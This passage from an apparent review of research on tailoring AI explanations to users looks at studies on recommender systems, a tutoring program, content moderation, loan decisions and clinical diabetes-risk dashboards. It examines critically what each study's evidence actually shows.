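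The experiments also did not test the effect of matching explanations to the user, because no participant received an explanation built around someone else's interests. They compared only one way of personalising with one fixed choice of features, and a different way of choosing features might have produced better results.

### Songs, and explanations that fit a personality

In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022) explored how a music recommender should explain its recommendations to people who differ in need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking), musical sophistication and openness. They aimed to design explanations that fit the preferences associated with each characteristic.

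In an earlier study, *To Explain or not to Explain*, Millecamp, Htun and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of personal characteristics when a system explains music recommendations. Millecamp, Naveed and colleagues (2019) compared music recommendations with recommendations for digital cameras, where a bad choice costs more. Their participants used a version without explanations and versions that explained three recommendation methods. The researchers examined whether need for cognition changed how people perceived the system.

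Preferences and perceptions are worth knowing because people may ignore an explanation they find tedious. But participants in Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment clearly preferred the explanations that misled them more. Fitting an explanation to the preferences of people who enjoy thinking therefore doesn't show that it helps them choose songs. The before-and-after measure would work well for songs, because a listener can rate a song from its explanation, hear it in three minutes and rate it again.

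### Explanations written by language models

Language models have made personalised explanations cheap to write, and recent studies have tested them on much larger groups. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, gave 759 Americans film recommendations with no explanation, with a generic explanation of the film's merits, or with one that linked the film to others they had seen. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7:

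| | No explanation | Generic | Linked to viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Usefulness for deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Linking the film to people's viewing history made them significantly more willing to watch it than the generic explanation did, but they did not find the explanation significantly more useful for deciding. The usefulness score is also only people's own opinion, since nobody watched the films and rated them again. The system had data on which films people had watched but not on whether they had enjoyed them, and Feng and colleagues observed that the language model tended to treat watching a film as liking it. An explanation could therefore mislead someone by giving a film they had hated as a reason to watch another.

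*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) uses a recommender whose method is simple enough to describe. It models each person as a mixture of five types of viewer. If someone is 60% a type that would give a film 5 stars and 40% a type that would give it 3, the predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. The recommender does not look up individual films the person liked, so an explanation that cites those films misdescribes how it works.

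The 326 participants, all from a Belgian university, nevertheless rated explanations based on their favourite films as more transparent than explanations based on the viewer types. The difference was small and may be due to the language model's instructions, which ruled out any mention of the viewer types' weights. As a result, the supposedly faithful explanations revealed little about the recommender. A typical explanation recommended *Forrest Gump* for its emotional story and deep characters. The instructions also asked for text that sparked curiosity, which is closer to advertising than to helping someone decide.

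Participants gave the films similar ratings whether or not they received an explanation. Manderlier and colleagues suggest that explanations may still make people more willing to watch a film, because participants who received them tended to agree that they did. But the group without explanations did not answer that question, so the two groups' willingness to watch can't be compared.

People can prefer an explanation with invented details about the user to one based on the recommender's actual reasoning. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, generated explanations for film recommendations from different amounts of information, and 216 people rated five kinds of them from 1 to 5. The lowest average, 3.12, went to explanations based only on the recommender's actual reasoning, for example that *Dark Water* is a drama,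 like *Interstellar*, which the user had watched. The highest, 3.63, went to a kind for which the language model was told only the film's title, that the reader was a layperson and that the explanation should make the system more transparent. The model made up the user's tastes or viewing history.

Participants were judging explanations written for other people, so they could not notice false claims as easily as a real user would. Length may also have affected the ratings, since the explanations based on the actual reasoning were about one sentence long, and people generally rated longer and harder-to-read texts higher. The four more popular kinds scored within 0.14 points of one another, so the result is not evidence that people prefer invented explanations. It does show that an explanation can be rated highly without being true, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts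 separately.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that these explanations can be persuasive but inaccurate. It suggests letting the language model retrieve up-to-date facts about the user and the item, which could make the explanations more accurate. But a company that chose explanations by popularity might not notice the improvement.

None of these three studies collected a second rating after people had watched the film, so they can't show how much liking an explanation differs from being helped by it. An experiment outside recommendation comes closer, because its questions had right answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an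 AI prediction, and most also saw a language model's explanation of it, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but did not detectably improve people's accuracy.

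## Personality: a tutoring system, and a search for traits worth tailoring to

Most of the recommender studies measured whether people liked an explanation or wanted to watch the recommended film. Researchers can evaluate a tutoring program more strictly by testing students before and after they use it. Researchers at the University of British Columbia used such a program to find out whether a student's personality should determine how the program explains its advice.

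### The tutor, its hints and the pages behind them

The program teaches AC-3, an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which every variable needs a value that breaks no rule. Suppose A and B can each be 1, 2 or 3, and A must be smaller than B. A can't be 3, because no value of B is larger, and B can't be 1, because no value of A is smaller. AC-3 removes impossible values like these, one rule at a time, until it finds no more. If a variable still has several possible values, the algorithm splits the problem into cases and solves each one.

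On the screen, the variables and rules form a network. Students can click on a rule to apply it, go through the algorithm in small steps, let it run automatically, or reset the problem. Some ways of using these controls are more closely associated with learning than others, and the program gives hints to students whose actions suggest that they are learning little.

*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tutoring program predicts how well a student will learn. Researchers had recorded the actions of 110 earlier students and tested what they learned. Software sorted those students into a higher-learning and a lower-learning group and extracted weighted rules that distinguished the two. Frequent resetting, for example, indicates the lower group. For each new student, the program adds up the weights of the lower-group rules that match the student's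 actions and divides by the total weight of all lower-group rules. It scores the higher group the same way. In one example, the matching lower-group rules have a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383, which gives a score of 0.31. The student matches none of the higher-group rules and scores 0 there, so the program predicts lower learning.

The system then ranks the possible hints by the weights of the rules behind them. In this example, resetting less often scores 98, running the algorithm automatically less often scores 87, and pausing longer after each small step scores 18, so the system advises the student to use the reset button less. In an earlier experiment with two groups of 19, students who received hints learned the algorithm better than those who did not.

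Conati and colleagues added explanations of the hints. A button marked "Why am I delivered this hint?" opens the first of six pages:

| Page | What it explains |
|---|---|
| Why this hint? | How the program classifies students, and how that led to the hint |
| Why lower learning? | Which of the student's actions led to the prediction |
| Why these rules? | How the rules came from data about earlier students |
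| How was the score computed? | The sums of weights for each group |
| How was the hint chosen? | The ranked list of possible hints |
| How was the rank calculated? | The weights behind one hint's rank |

The pages give a sound but incomplete account of the program. Conati and colleagues left out the details of the clustering and rule extraction because they thought these would be too complicated. They prioritized the "why" pages after a pilot study in which nine students asked why they had received a hint more often than they asked how the program had chosen it.

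### Eleven characteristics and one learning test

Conati and colleagues measured eleven characteristics that might affect how students respond to explanations. These included reading proficiency, visual memory, two kinds of curiosity and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Two of the eleven became the basis for later work:

- **Need for cognition**, the enjoyment of effortful thinking that also came up with the music recommenders, ranges from −36 to 36 on the questionnaire.
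- **Conscientiousness** covers self-control and the planning, organising and carrying out of tasks. The study measured it on a scale from 1 to 7 with the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has only two questions for each of the Big Five.

The researchers recruited 72 students with some background in computer science. Each spent two and a half to three hours reading a textbook chapter, taking a test, using the program to solve three problems and taking a second test. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at. The program never gave 25 students a hint because it classified them as not needing one. Of the rest, 30 received hints with explanations they could open, and 17 received the same hints without explanations.

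Six of the 30 students who could open explanations never did, so the main comparison was between the other 24 and the 17 students without explanations. Learning gain was the improvement between the tests as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, a student who goes from 8 to 14 out of 20 has gained 6 of a possible 12 points, or 0.5. The average gain was 0.49 with explanations and 0.45 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

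Students who had read the explanations trusted the program more to give appropriate hints, found the hints more helpful and were keener to have them again. However, they did not learn detectably more, and they were not significantly more likely to say that they understood why they had received the hints.

Even the rise in trust may be partly an artefact. Three of the six students who never opened an explanation had little use for the hints, and one of them expected the explanation to be equally useless. Excluding these students removed some sceptics from the explanation group, but any similar students without access to explanations stayed in the comparison.

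Three characteristics made a difference. Among the 24 students who opened explanations, those with a higher need for cognition spent longer looking at them. Students with low conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations than without, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. With explanations, good readers found the hints less confusing and weaker readers found them more confusing.

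The result for conscientiousness is the only one about learning, and it is fragile. Its p-value was 0.035, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would appear in 3.5% of such studies if conscientiousness made no difference. But Conati and colleagues tested eleven characteristics one at a time, and they corrected for the number of outcomes they measured but not for the number of characteristics. If none of the characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold.

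The reading result has stronger statistical support and an obvious cause, since the pages contained a lot of text. But it may not justify tailoring, because shorter pages with more pictures, which Conati and colleagues suggest for weaker readers, might suit good readers just as well.

### Explanations that open by themselves

If both personality results are real, students with low conscientiousness would benefit from the explanations, but those who also have a low need for cognition are unlikely to read much of them. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, designed a version of the program for students low in both traits. It kept the text of the explanations but opened the first page together with the hint. Students who tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds got a message about the value of the explanations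 and had to confirm that they wanted to close them. In the first study, 27 seconds was the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent on the explanations.

Bahel and colleagues recruited only students who scored below the first study's medians on both traits, which excluded about 70% of potential participants. Their analysis included the 20 students who used the new version and received hints, along with 16 who used the original version, which gave explanations on request.

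| | Explanations on request | First page shown at once |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 16 | 20 |
| Went beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Average attention to explanations per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

(The averages leave out a few students with extreme values or, for attention, missing eye-tracking data.)

Opening the page automatically seems to have made most of the difference. Only seven of the 16 students with the original version opened an explanation. Of the others, three hadn't noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, and two didn't want to be distracted from the problem. The message discouraging students from closing the page early had little effect. Ten students received it and seven dismissed it, while the other three stayed for another 10, 20 and 28 seconds. Four of the seven had already spent more than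 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, so there was little reason to keep them there longer.

Students with the new version were also more likely to say that they understood in general why they received hints. However, they tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing than did students who had chosen to open them. These differences were not statistically significant, but they are plausible because the explanation window covered part of the problem. Some students complained that the hints and explanations appeared too often.

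Bahel and colleagues report a standardised difference (*d*) in learning of 2.88, meaning that the average with the new version was 2.88 standard deviations above the average with the original. They count anything above 1.2 as very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with the new version would have learned more than a randomly chosen student with the original about 98% of the time.

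Educational software rarely makes that much difference, and the rest of the data give reasons to doubt that this change did. The explanations were about the hints and did not teach the algorithm. If students received as many hints as in the first study, 2.6 on average, the new version added little more than a minute of reading to a session of up to two and a half hours. The explanations may have persuaded students to follow the hints, which could have a larger effect than the extra reading. But the comparison group also had an unusually low average gain of 0.2, less than half of what students gained without explanations in the first study. The scores also varied less in the second study. With the spread implied by the first study's results, the same gap of 0.5 would give a *d* of about 1.5, which is still very large. The groups were so small that a few unusual students could have changed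 the results considerably.

Bahel and colleagues found a moderate correlation between attention to the explanations and learning, but this does not show that reading them helped, because the correlation was calculated across both groups together. The group with the new version paid more attention to the explanations and also learned more, so a correlation would appear even if reading made no difference within either group. The two students who read furthest beyond the first page in the original version learned very little.

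Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't show that matching the explanation to the student's personality mattered. No student high in either trait received the new version, so half of the matching test described at the start is missing. Perhaps highly conscientious students would also have gone from 0.2 to 0.7, in which case the designers should open the page for everyone and drop the personality questionnaire. The first study gives some reason to expect otherwise, since highly conscientious students tended to learn less with explanations than without. But that is the fragile result discussed above, and it came from explanations given on request.

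### Eight characteristics and a comment filter

A larger experiment found much less reason to tailor explanations to personality. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, recruited 149 people online to act as moderators on a social media platform. A classifier had labelled 100 comments as toxic or non-toxic, and participants had 20 minutes to check as many as they could. For each comment, they saw the ten words that had most influenced the label according to LIME, with a bar showing each word's weight. In one complaint about political correctness, "bastard" had a weight of 0.83 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants could change a label or adjust the weights.

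Nimmo and colleagues looked at eight characteristics: age, gender, previous experience with AI and the Big Five traits. They tested whether these predicted how many suggestions and changes participants made, how much they trusted the system, how well they said they understood it, and how many points out of 15 they scored on 12 questions about it.

In the main analyses, only age and openness predicted actual understanding. On average, someone 30 years older scored about 1.7 points lower, and each extra point of openness on the seven-point scale was associated with a score about half a point lower. The model with age and all five personality traits explained only about 11% of the variation in people's scores. None of the eight characteristics clearly predicted how much people engaged with the system or trusted it.

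In the same data, participants who said they understood the system did no better on the questions than those who said they didn't (the correlation between perceived and actual understanding was 0.01). Trust was weakly correlated with perceived understanding (0.20) but not with actual understanding (0.03). However, a single question is a crude measure of perceived understanding.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they ask whether personalisation is a "rabbit hole". They suspect that researchers study traits partly because the data are easy to get. Recruitment platforms provide people's age and gender, and a short questionnaire measures their personality. Earlier papers on traits also inspire new ones, and personality is a convenient explanation when people respond differently to a system.

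Their practical objections are stronger. A questionnaire is worth filling in only for a system that someone will use repeatedly, and few systems that give explanations to laypeople get repeated use. Designers also don't know how to use the answers. If older people understand less, for example, designers still have to find out what would help them. Nimmo and colleagues think researchers should first work out what larger groups, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators, need from an explanation.

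### What one kind of explanation can't reveal

The experiment has an important limit, which Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge: everyone saw the same kind of explanation. It could therefore show who understood word weights better, but not whether different people would do better with different explanations. Suppose the experiment had also tested explanations based on similar past comments, with these invented scores out of 15:

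| | Word weights | Similar comments |
|---|---|---|
| People high in some trait | 10 | 12 |
| People low in that trait | 10 | 8 |

A researcher who tested only word weights would find that the trait made no difference. But with equal numbers in each group, the average score would be 10 points if everyone got the same explanation and 11 if explanations were tailored.

A trait can also predict understanding without helping to choose an explanation. For example, older participants might score two points lower with every kind of explanation. Some of the questions were about how to use the interface, so older participants may have found the software harder to use. The results for age and openness are therefore weak evidence for tailoring, and the lack of other results is weak evidence against it.

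The Ten-Item Personality Inventory also measures openness less reliably than the other traits. Nimmo and colleagues found it counter-intuitive that more open people trusted the system less, and they suspect a measurement error. They didn't measure need for cognition, although they consider the research on it promising.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) did measure it, and varied the explanation. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Some worked alone, and some saw only an AI system's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation: similar past applicants, feature attributions, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. The AI was correct on five of the eight loans.

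People with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than people with a low one, and they found the task no easier. The estimate of the difference in accuracy is fairly precise. If the low group got 60% of the decisions right, the high group would plausibly have got between about 56% and 65%. Both groups ranked the details of the application first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano had expected the low group to give the information about the AI more weight than the explanation.

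This is better evidence than Nimmo and colleagues could offer, but Cau and Spano's main test compared the overall accuracy of the two groups. It can't show whether one group did best with counterfactuals and the other with past applicants. Checking that would mean comparing groups of about 24 people, which is enough to detect only a large difference.

Need for cognition may matter mostly when people have to make an effort to get or use an explanation. Cau and Spano discuss this as a possible reason why the trait matters in some experiments and not in others. In the tutoring program, students had to click a button and go through several pages, while in the loan experiment the explanation was already on the screen. The same pattern appeared in two music-recommender studies, where an effect of need for cognition disappeared once the explanations were always visible. If effort is the reason,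 a designer can deal with the trait by making the explanation easy to reach, without finding out which users have it. But the evidence is mixed, since Cau and Spano found no effect in another experiment, about job applications, even though participants had to ask for the explanations.

### Persuading each type of pupil

Some evidence from schools favours personality matching, but for a different outcome. Takami, Flanagan and colleagues (2023), in *Personality-based tailored explainable recommendation for trustworthy smart learning system*, studied 217 pupils in ten high school mathematics classes who used software that recommended quizzes. The researchers used the Big Five and how good the pupils thought they were at mathematics to sort them into three types: diligent, fearful and agreeable.

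In five of the classes, each recommendation came with an extra persuasive message tailored to the pupil's personality type. Earlier research suggested that conscientious people respond to authority, fearful people to reminders of a commitment, and agreeable people to people they like. The messages used statistics such as how many top achievers had solved a quiz, or how many tasks the pupil's classmates had completed. Over 18 days, these pupils used the recommendations significantly more than pupils in the other five classes.

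The other classes received only the standard explanation of the quiz. A message about top achievers might have encouraged fearful and agreeable pupils too, so the result doesn't show that matching messages to personality mattered. The messages also gave pupils a reason to do the quiz but didn't explain how the software had chosen it. Greater use is therefore evidence that the messages persuaded pupils, but not that pupils understood the recommender.

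Interest in personality has continued with language models. *PATS* (2026) proposes tutors that choose a teaching strategy for a high or low level of each Big Five trait. For example, the tutor would break a task into smaller parts and supervise each step for students low in conscientiousness. PATS tailors the teaching rather than explanations of the AI, and it takes its strategies from classroom research. That research shows that personality correlates with how people learn, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that a student needs a different strategy.

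### Watching what people do

A system can also adapt to people's behaviour without measuring their personality. Bahel and colleagues suggest that their tutor could stop opening explanations automatically when a student's attention to them declines. In their study, students looked at the first page for up to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, but for no more than about 5 seconds from the fourth time on.

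Overreliance, or following the AI when it is wrong, is a more direct target. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about choosing a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation. The researchers counted how often each person gave the AI's answer when it was not the best medicine, then divided people into a high and a low half.

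In two experiments, with 159 and 316 participants, people's overreliance in the first half of a session predicted their overreliance in the second half. Judging from the second experiment's statistics, roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same overreliance group, compared with the half expected by chance. None of the Big Five personality traits was a statistically significant predictor of overreliance, and neither was need for cognition. Swaroop and colleagues caution that they measured the traits with only a few questions each.

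They then looked at whether the two groups needed different help. In one condition, each participant saw the AI's recommendation and explanation alongside some puzzles, and only after answering others. Both groups used both versions, so it was possible to compare which version worked better for each group. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who relied too much on the AI got 55% right when they saw its recommendation immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about equally accurate either way, but faster when they saw the recommendation immediately. The best version therefore differed between the groups, if speed counts as well as accuracy.

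This is the most promising result for tailoring in this line of research, but it is tentative. It comes from an exploratory analysis of about 46 people who worked under time pressure, and the program did not adapt to any of them. A real system that classified people once, halfway through a session, would put about a third of them in the wrong group. Misclassifying someone who relies too much on the AI could lead to many fewer correct answers on hard puzzles, while misclassifying others would mostly slow them down. If accuracy matters more than time, it might be safer to make everyone answer the hard puzzles first.

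Trust is another signal that can change during a session. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people a supporting explanation when their trust in the AI is low, because they may otherwise reject good advice. Giving one every time could lead them to accept bad advice, since a long, plausible explanation can persuade people who don't check it. The experiment was therefore designed to compare explanations at moments of low trust with explanations at every decision and with no adaptation. Comparing only with no adaptation could not separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of having explanations.

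Zana Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos, who also worked on the alien puzzles, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the best results, to choose the kind of support people received. AlphaGalileo's press release *AI Recommendations* reports that in both of their experiments people made significantly more accurate decisions with adaptive support optimised for accuracy than with fixed support that gave them the answers. In many cases, people and the AI together did better than either alone. But giving people the answers is a weak comparison, because it can encourage overreliance. Some of the benefit may have come from making people think for themselves more often, which a fixed system could also do.

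Adapting to behaviour is also difficult because the system's help can change the behaviour it measures. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, found signs that people learn different strategies for using an AI depending on the help they have received. Someone who seems to rely too much on the AI may have learned to do so from a run of good recommendations, and may stop after being made to answer before seeing its recommendation. A system that adapts to overreliance would therefore have to keep measuring it.

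## Domain knowledge: explaining diabetes risk to clinicians

Readers also differ in how much they know about the subject, and even an expert may get little from an explanation that doesn't connect with what they know. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, give the example of a system that recommends changing a drug's dose and explains the recommendation with three numbers (age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15). These show what moved the model's output, but the clinician also needs to know why the new dose makes medical sense for this patient and whether it fits established practice, which the numbers don't show.

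In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) built a prototype for doctors treating type 2 diabetes, which often leads to chronic kidney disease.

### A risk score, and the knowledge added to it

When a doctor first diagnoses type 2 diabetes, the model predicts whether the patient will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. It uses only the patient's age group, sex and past diagnoses. SHAP shows how much each of these contributed to the prediction.

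Chari and colleagues connected this output to the patient's history, the meaning of the predicted risk, and medical knowledge about the factors behind it. With clinicians' help, they settled on five types of question, about the state of the patient's diabetes, how the risk compares with other people's, the factors behind the risk, laboratory results, and medication. The software answers the first two types from the patient's data and the model's output, and the other three by searching the American Diabetes Association's 2021 treatment guidelines.

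BERT, a language model from 2018, selects the passages most likely to answer the question. On its own, it selected some odd ones, such as a sentence about dementia for a question about an abdominal hernia. Chari and colleagues therefore added software that recognises the names of diseases and drugs, and a medical classification that arranges diseases in a tree. The fewer steps between two diseases in the tree, the more likely a passage about one applies to the other, so advice on respiratory disease can be used for asthma. A separate program checks whether a patient's result falls within the range a passage mentions, which BERT couldn't do.

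The risk model behind these explanations is weak. Chari and colleagues chose it from four candidates because it flagged 98% of the patients who went on to develop kidney disease, but only 14% of the patients it flagged developed the disease. Given one patient who will develop the disease and one who won't, it gives the first a higher score only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With such poor ranking, it can hardly flag 98% of cases without also flagging most of the other patients.

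The model's probabilities are worse, with a Brier score of 0.62. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so lower is better. Predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25. Chari and colleagues mistakenly treat the high score as a strength. Their dashboard shows a risk of 66.35% for one patient, which a doctor should not take to mean a two-in-three chance of disease.

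### One patient, five questions

*Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), an earlier pilot, follows a doctor's questions about one high-risk patient. The model estimated this patient's risk of kidney disease at 0.83. The patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was very high, at 10% or more.

| Doctor's question | Source of the answer | Answer, shortened |
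|---|---|---|
| Why is the risk high? | SHAP | A chart of the most influential diagnoses and personal details |
| How is the patient's diabetes? | Patient's record | HbA1c of 10 or more; other conditions include mood disorders and abnormal blood fats |
| What should be done if HbA1c is above 10? | Guidelines | Consider starting insulin early |
| Would a GLP-1 drug suit this patient? | Guidelines, record and predicted risk | It has a neutral effect on heart disease and slows diabetic kidney disease, so the patient will probably tolerate it |
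| Which drugs suit patients with complications? | Guidelines | An SGLT2 inhibitor, or a GLP-1 drug with proven cardiovascular benefit |

The approach can give doctors information that no list of influential diagnoses would contain. For example, the answer about GLP-1 drugs, a family of diabetes medicines, cites a high risk of kidney disease as a reason to consider a drug that protects the kidneys. This answer was the hardest to produce, because it needed information from a table that the software could not yet extract.

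A specialist would notice faults in the answer. A drug can slow kidney disease and still have side effects that a patient can't tolerate. The table also seems inconsistent, since the effect of GLP-1 drugs on heart disease is neutral in one answer, but the next includes GLP-1 drugs that benefit the heart. Both can be true if GLP-1 drugs differ in their effects on the heart, but the reader has to know that already.

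### How often the search found a relevant passage

For the 2023 version, Chari and colleagues compared the search results with passages that the first author had marked as relevant.

| | 71 questions about diseases | 6 questions about drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Top passage relevant, BERT alone | 47% | 91% |
| Top passage relevant, with medical knowledge added | 47% | 90% |
| Share of top five relevant, BERT alone | 38% | 75% |
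| Share of top five relevant, with medical knowledge added | 42% | 86% |

For diseases, the first passage a doctor read was irrelevant more often than not. Adding medical knowledge improved the top five passages but not the first, and it reduced the share of all relevant passages that appeared in BERT's top ten from 24% to 19%. On 12 questions whose answers a medical expert had checked, BERT's top passage was relevant only 36% of the time. The drug results are much better, perhaps because guidelines mention drugs by name, but six questions are too few to rely on. The number-checking program was right in 14 of 18 cases.

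Today's language models are far more capable than BERT and would very probably search better, but a relevant passage can still be unhelpful. In answer to a question about treating high blood pressure, the dashboard quotes a long sentence on what to consider when setting targets, such as the risk of heart disease and the stage of any kidney disease. The sentence refers the doctor to four other chapters and gives neither a target nor a treatment.

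### What four clinicians said

Chari and colleagues showed the dashboard to four clinicians, one at a time. Each looked at three patients from a set of 20, imagined preparing to treat them, and thought aloud while a researcher operated the dashboard.

All four saw value in connecting the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. Most also asked to see which risk factors a patient could change, as opposed to factors such as age. They wanted to know whether any current medicines might harm the kidneys, and whether the proposed ones were safe for this patient. Chari and colleagues counted twelve needs, six of which the system's question types could address. The question types could not pick out the factors that can be changed or suggest actions to reduce the risk.

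One request was for the patient's eGFR, a standard estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. The model did not use laboratory results, so the clinicians were asking for a direct measure of what it predicted from old diagnoses, and a dashboard can display that measure without any AI.

Another clinician asked, "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD [chronic kidney disease] risk?" There may be an indirect link, or the model may have picked up a coincidence. A doctor knows enough medicine to find the factor suspicious. A guideline passage about fractures would not show which explanation is right, because the model never used the guidelines. XPLAIN, a 1980s program, wrote a drug adviser from medical principles and explained the advice with the same facts used to produce it. Here the software adds the facts after the prediction is made, and they can make a prediction with no medical basis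 seem medically sound.

Meske and colleagues would accept some of this risk. They propose explanations that put plausibility in context ahead of strict correspondence to the algorithm "where appropriate", and would keep conventional XAI for auditing. Their evidence comes from six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. It covers what people need from explanations but doesn't show how the explanations affect their decisions. Such explanations could help a nurse learn why a procedure makes sense, but they are a poor way to check a recommended dose, because a fluent medical rationale for a wrong dose makes the mistake harder to catch.

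The panel's approval is also weak evidence that the dashboard would improve treatment. Nobody compared the clinicians' decisions with and without the passages, and in an earlier experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, people's ratings predicted their performance poorly.

### Matching a question to a type of explanation

"Which drug instead?" and "what studies support this?" call for different explanations, and software needs some way to tell them apart. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, had designed one. An ontology is a machine-readable description of concepts and how they are related. Theirs defines nine types of explanation, each with a sample question and the conditions a system must meet to provide it. Five of them are:

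| Type | Question it answers | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Why this option and not the one I usually choose? | Two possible recommendations, and the facts for each |
| Counterfactual | What if this input were different? | Another set of inputs and the resulting recommendation |
| Scientific | What studies support this? | Evidence from the literature |
| Case-based | In what other situations did this recommendation apply? | A similar earlier case |
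| Trace-based | What steps led to this? | A record of the system's reasoning |

Suppose a doctor asks, "Why Drug B over Drug A?" The ontology classes this as a request for a contrastive explanation, which needs facts about both drugs. The system finds that the patient's record shows high blood sugar, which makes Drug A insufficient, and that Drug B is the preferred drug in the guidelines. These facts fill the slots in the explanation, and other software has to turn them into sentences. A system with no second recommendation to compare could not meet the conditions for a contrastive explanation, so a designer can see in advance what is missing.

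Chari and colleagues drew the explanation types from the literature and tried them out on a design study that had begun with three diabetes specialists. More than half the time, the clinicians needed either contextual explanations, which bring in the patient's wider situation, or "everyday" ones, which for them meant rules of thumb from experience. Guidelines are unlikely to contain such rules. The evaluation checked whether designers' questions, such as which kinds of model can produce a trace-based explanation, could be answered using the ontology, but it didn't have anyone read the explanations. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes version 2.0, which added six more types.

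*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) applies the ontology to a well-known diabetes dataset. One language model turns the user's question into a logical form and picks an explanation type, the software runs a method that the ontology lists for that type, and another language model writes up the result. Errors can enter at every step. The logical form scored 59% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The final text scored only 25% for faithfulness, an estimate of how much of the text is supported by the supplied material.

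In one worked example, the question is about a 55-year-old man, but the dataset contains only women. The explanation consists of a note that no record fully matches the question, followed by a summary of the data. A doctor who didn't know that the dataset contained only women could easily assume the summary was relevant to this patient.

Twenty students and researchers who worked with AI rated the explanations. Only a third were confident in the system, and only a third liked using it for decisions, even with neutral answers counted as positive. The highest figure, 93%, was for wanting to know more about what the AI had done, which could mean that the explanations made people curious or failed to satisfy their curiosity. The participants were not clinicians, and they made no medical decisions.

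### ConEX: correcting an explanation with outside knowledge

*ConEX* (Khaled and Ehab, 2024) proposes a more general design that adds contextual knowledge to any existing post-hoc explainer. A "context model" stores domain facts and the user's role, history and situation. A "mediator" fetches the relevant facts, and an "adaptor" uses them to rewrite the explainer's output.

They tried it on film recommendations. For *Lethal Weapon 4*, a version of LIME gave the most weight to film noir, a genre the film doesn't belong to. This was typical, since in 88% of test cases the top genre was not one of the recommended film's own. The adaptor works at three levels:

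1. It keeps only the film's actual genres and drops any that counted against it. This leaves comedy (0.322), action (0.312) and drama (0.062), so the film "has the genre Comedy".
2. It adds the share of the user's highly rated films that belong to each genre. Comedy gets 0.322 + 0.41 = 0.73 and action gets 0.312 + 0.50 = 0.81, so the explanation now cites action.
3. A language model works in the user's mood, company and time of day. For someone who was sad and with a partner in the morning, it wrote an enthusiastic paragraph ending "Don't miss out!"

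In a survey, 136 people compared explanations from the three levels for three films. They liked the first level least. The second level did best for honesty, transparency and overall trustworthiness, and the third level did best for knowledge of films, reflecting people's interests, and future use. Like most of the film studies described earlier, the survey measured preference, not whether the explanations helped people choose.

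The corrected explanations are easier to believe, but they may be less sound. Film noir did more than action to produce the recommendation, unless LIME was wrong, in which case there is little reason to trust its figure for action either. The second level also adds a model weight to a percentage of films, although the two have no common unit. Khaled and Ehab argue that leaving out irrelevant information is not misleading, and the stakes are low for a film recommendation.

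In medicine, the same filter could do harm. In their own example of an explanation that needs correcting, a system predicts diabetes in a nine-year-old because of the child's age. If an adaptor replaced age with a more sensible factor, the doctor would lose the clearest sign that something was wrong with the prediction. The adaptor can also discard a prediction whose explanation conflicts with domain knowledge. A patient could then miss a correct warning, whereas a film fan would miss only one suggestion. Chari and colleagues' dashboard, by contrast, left the skull fracture visible so that a clinician could question it.

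### What readers already know

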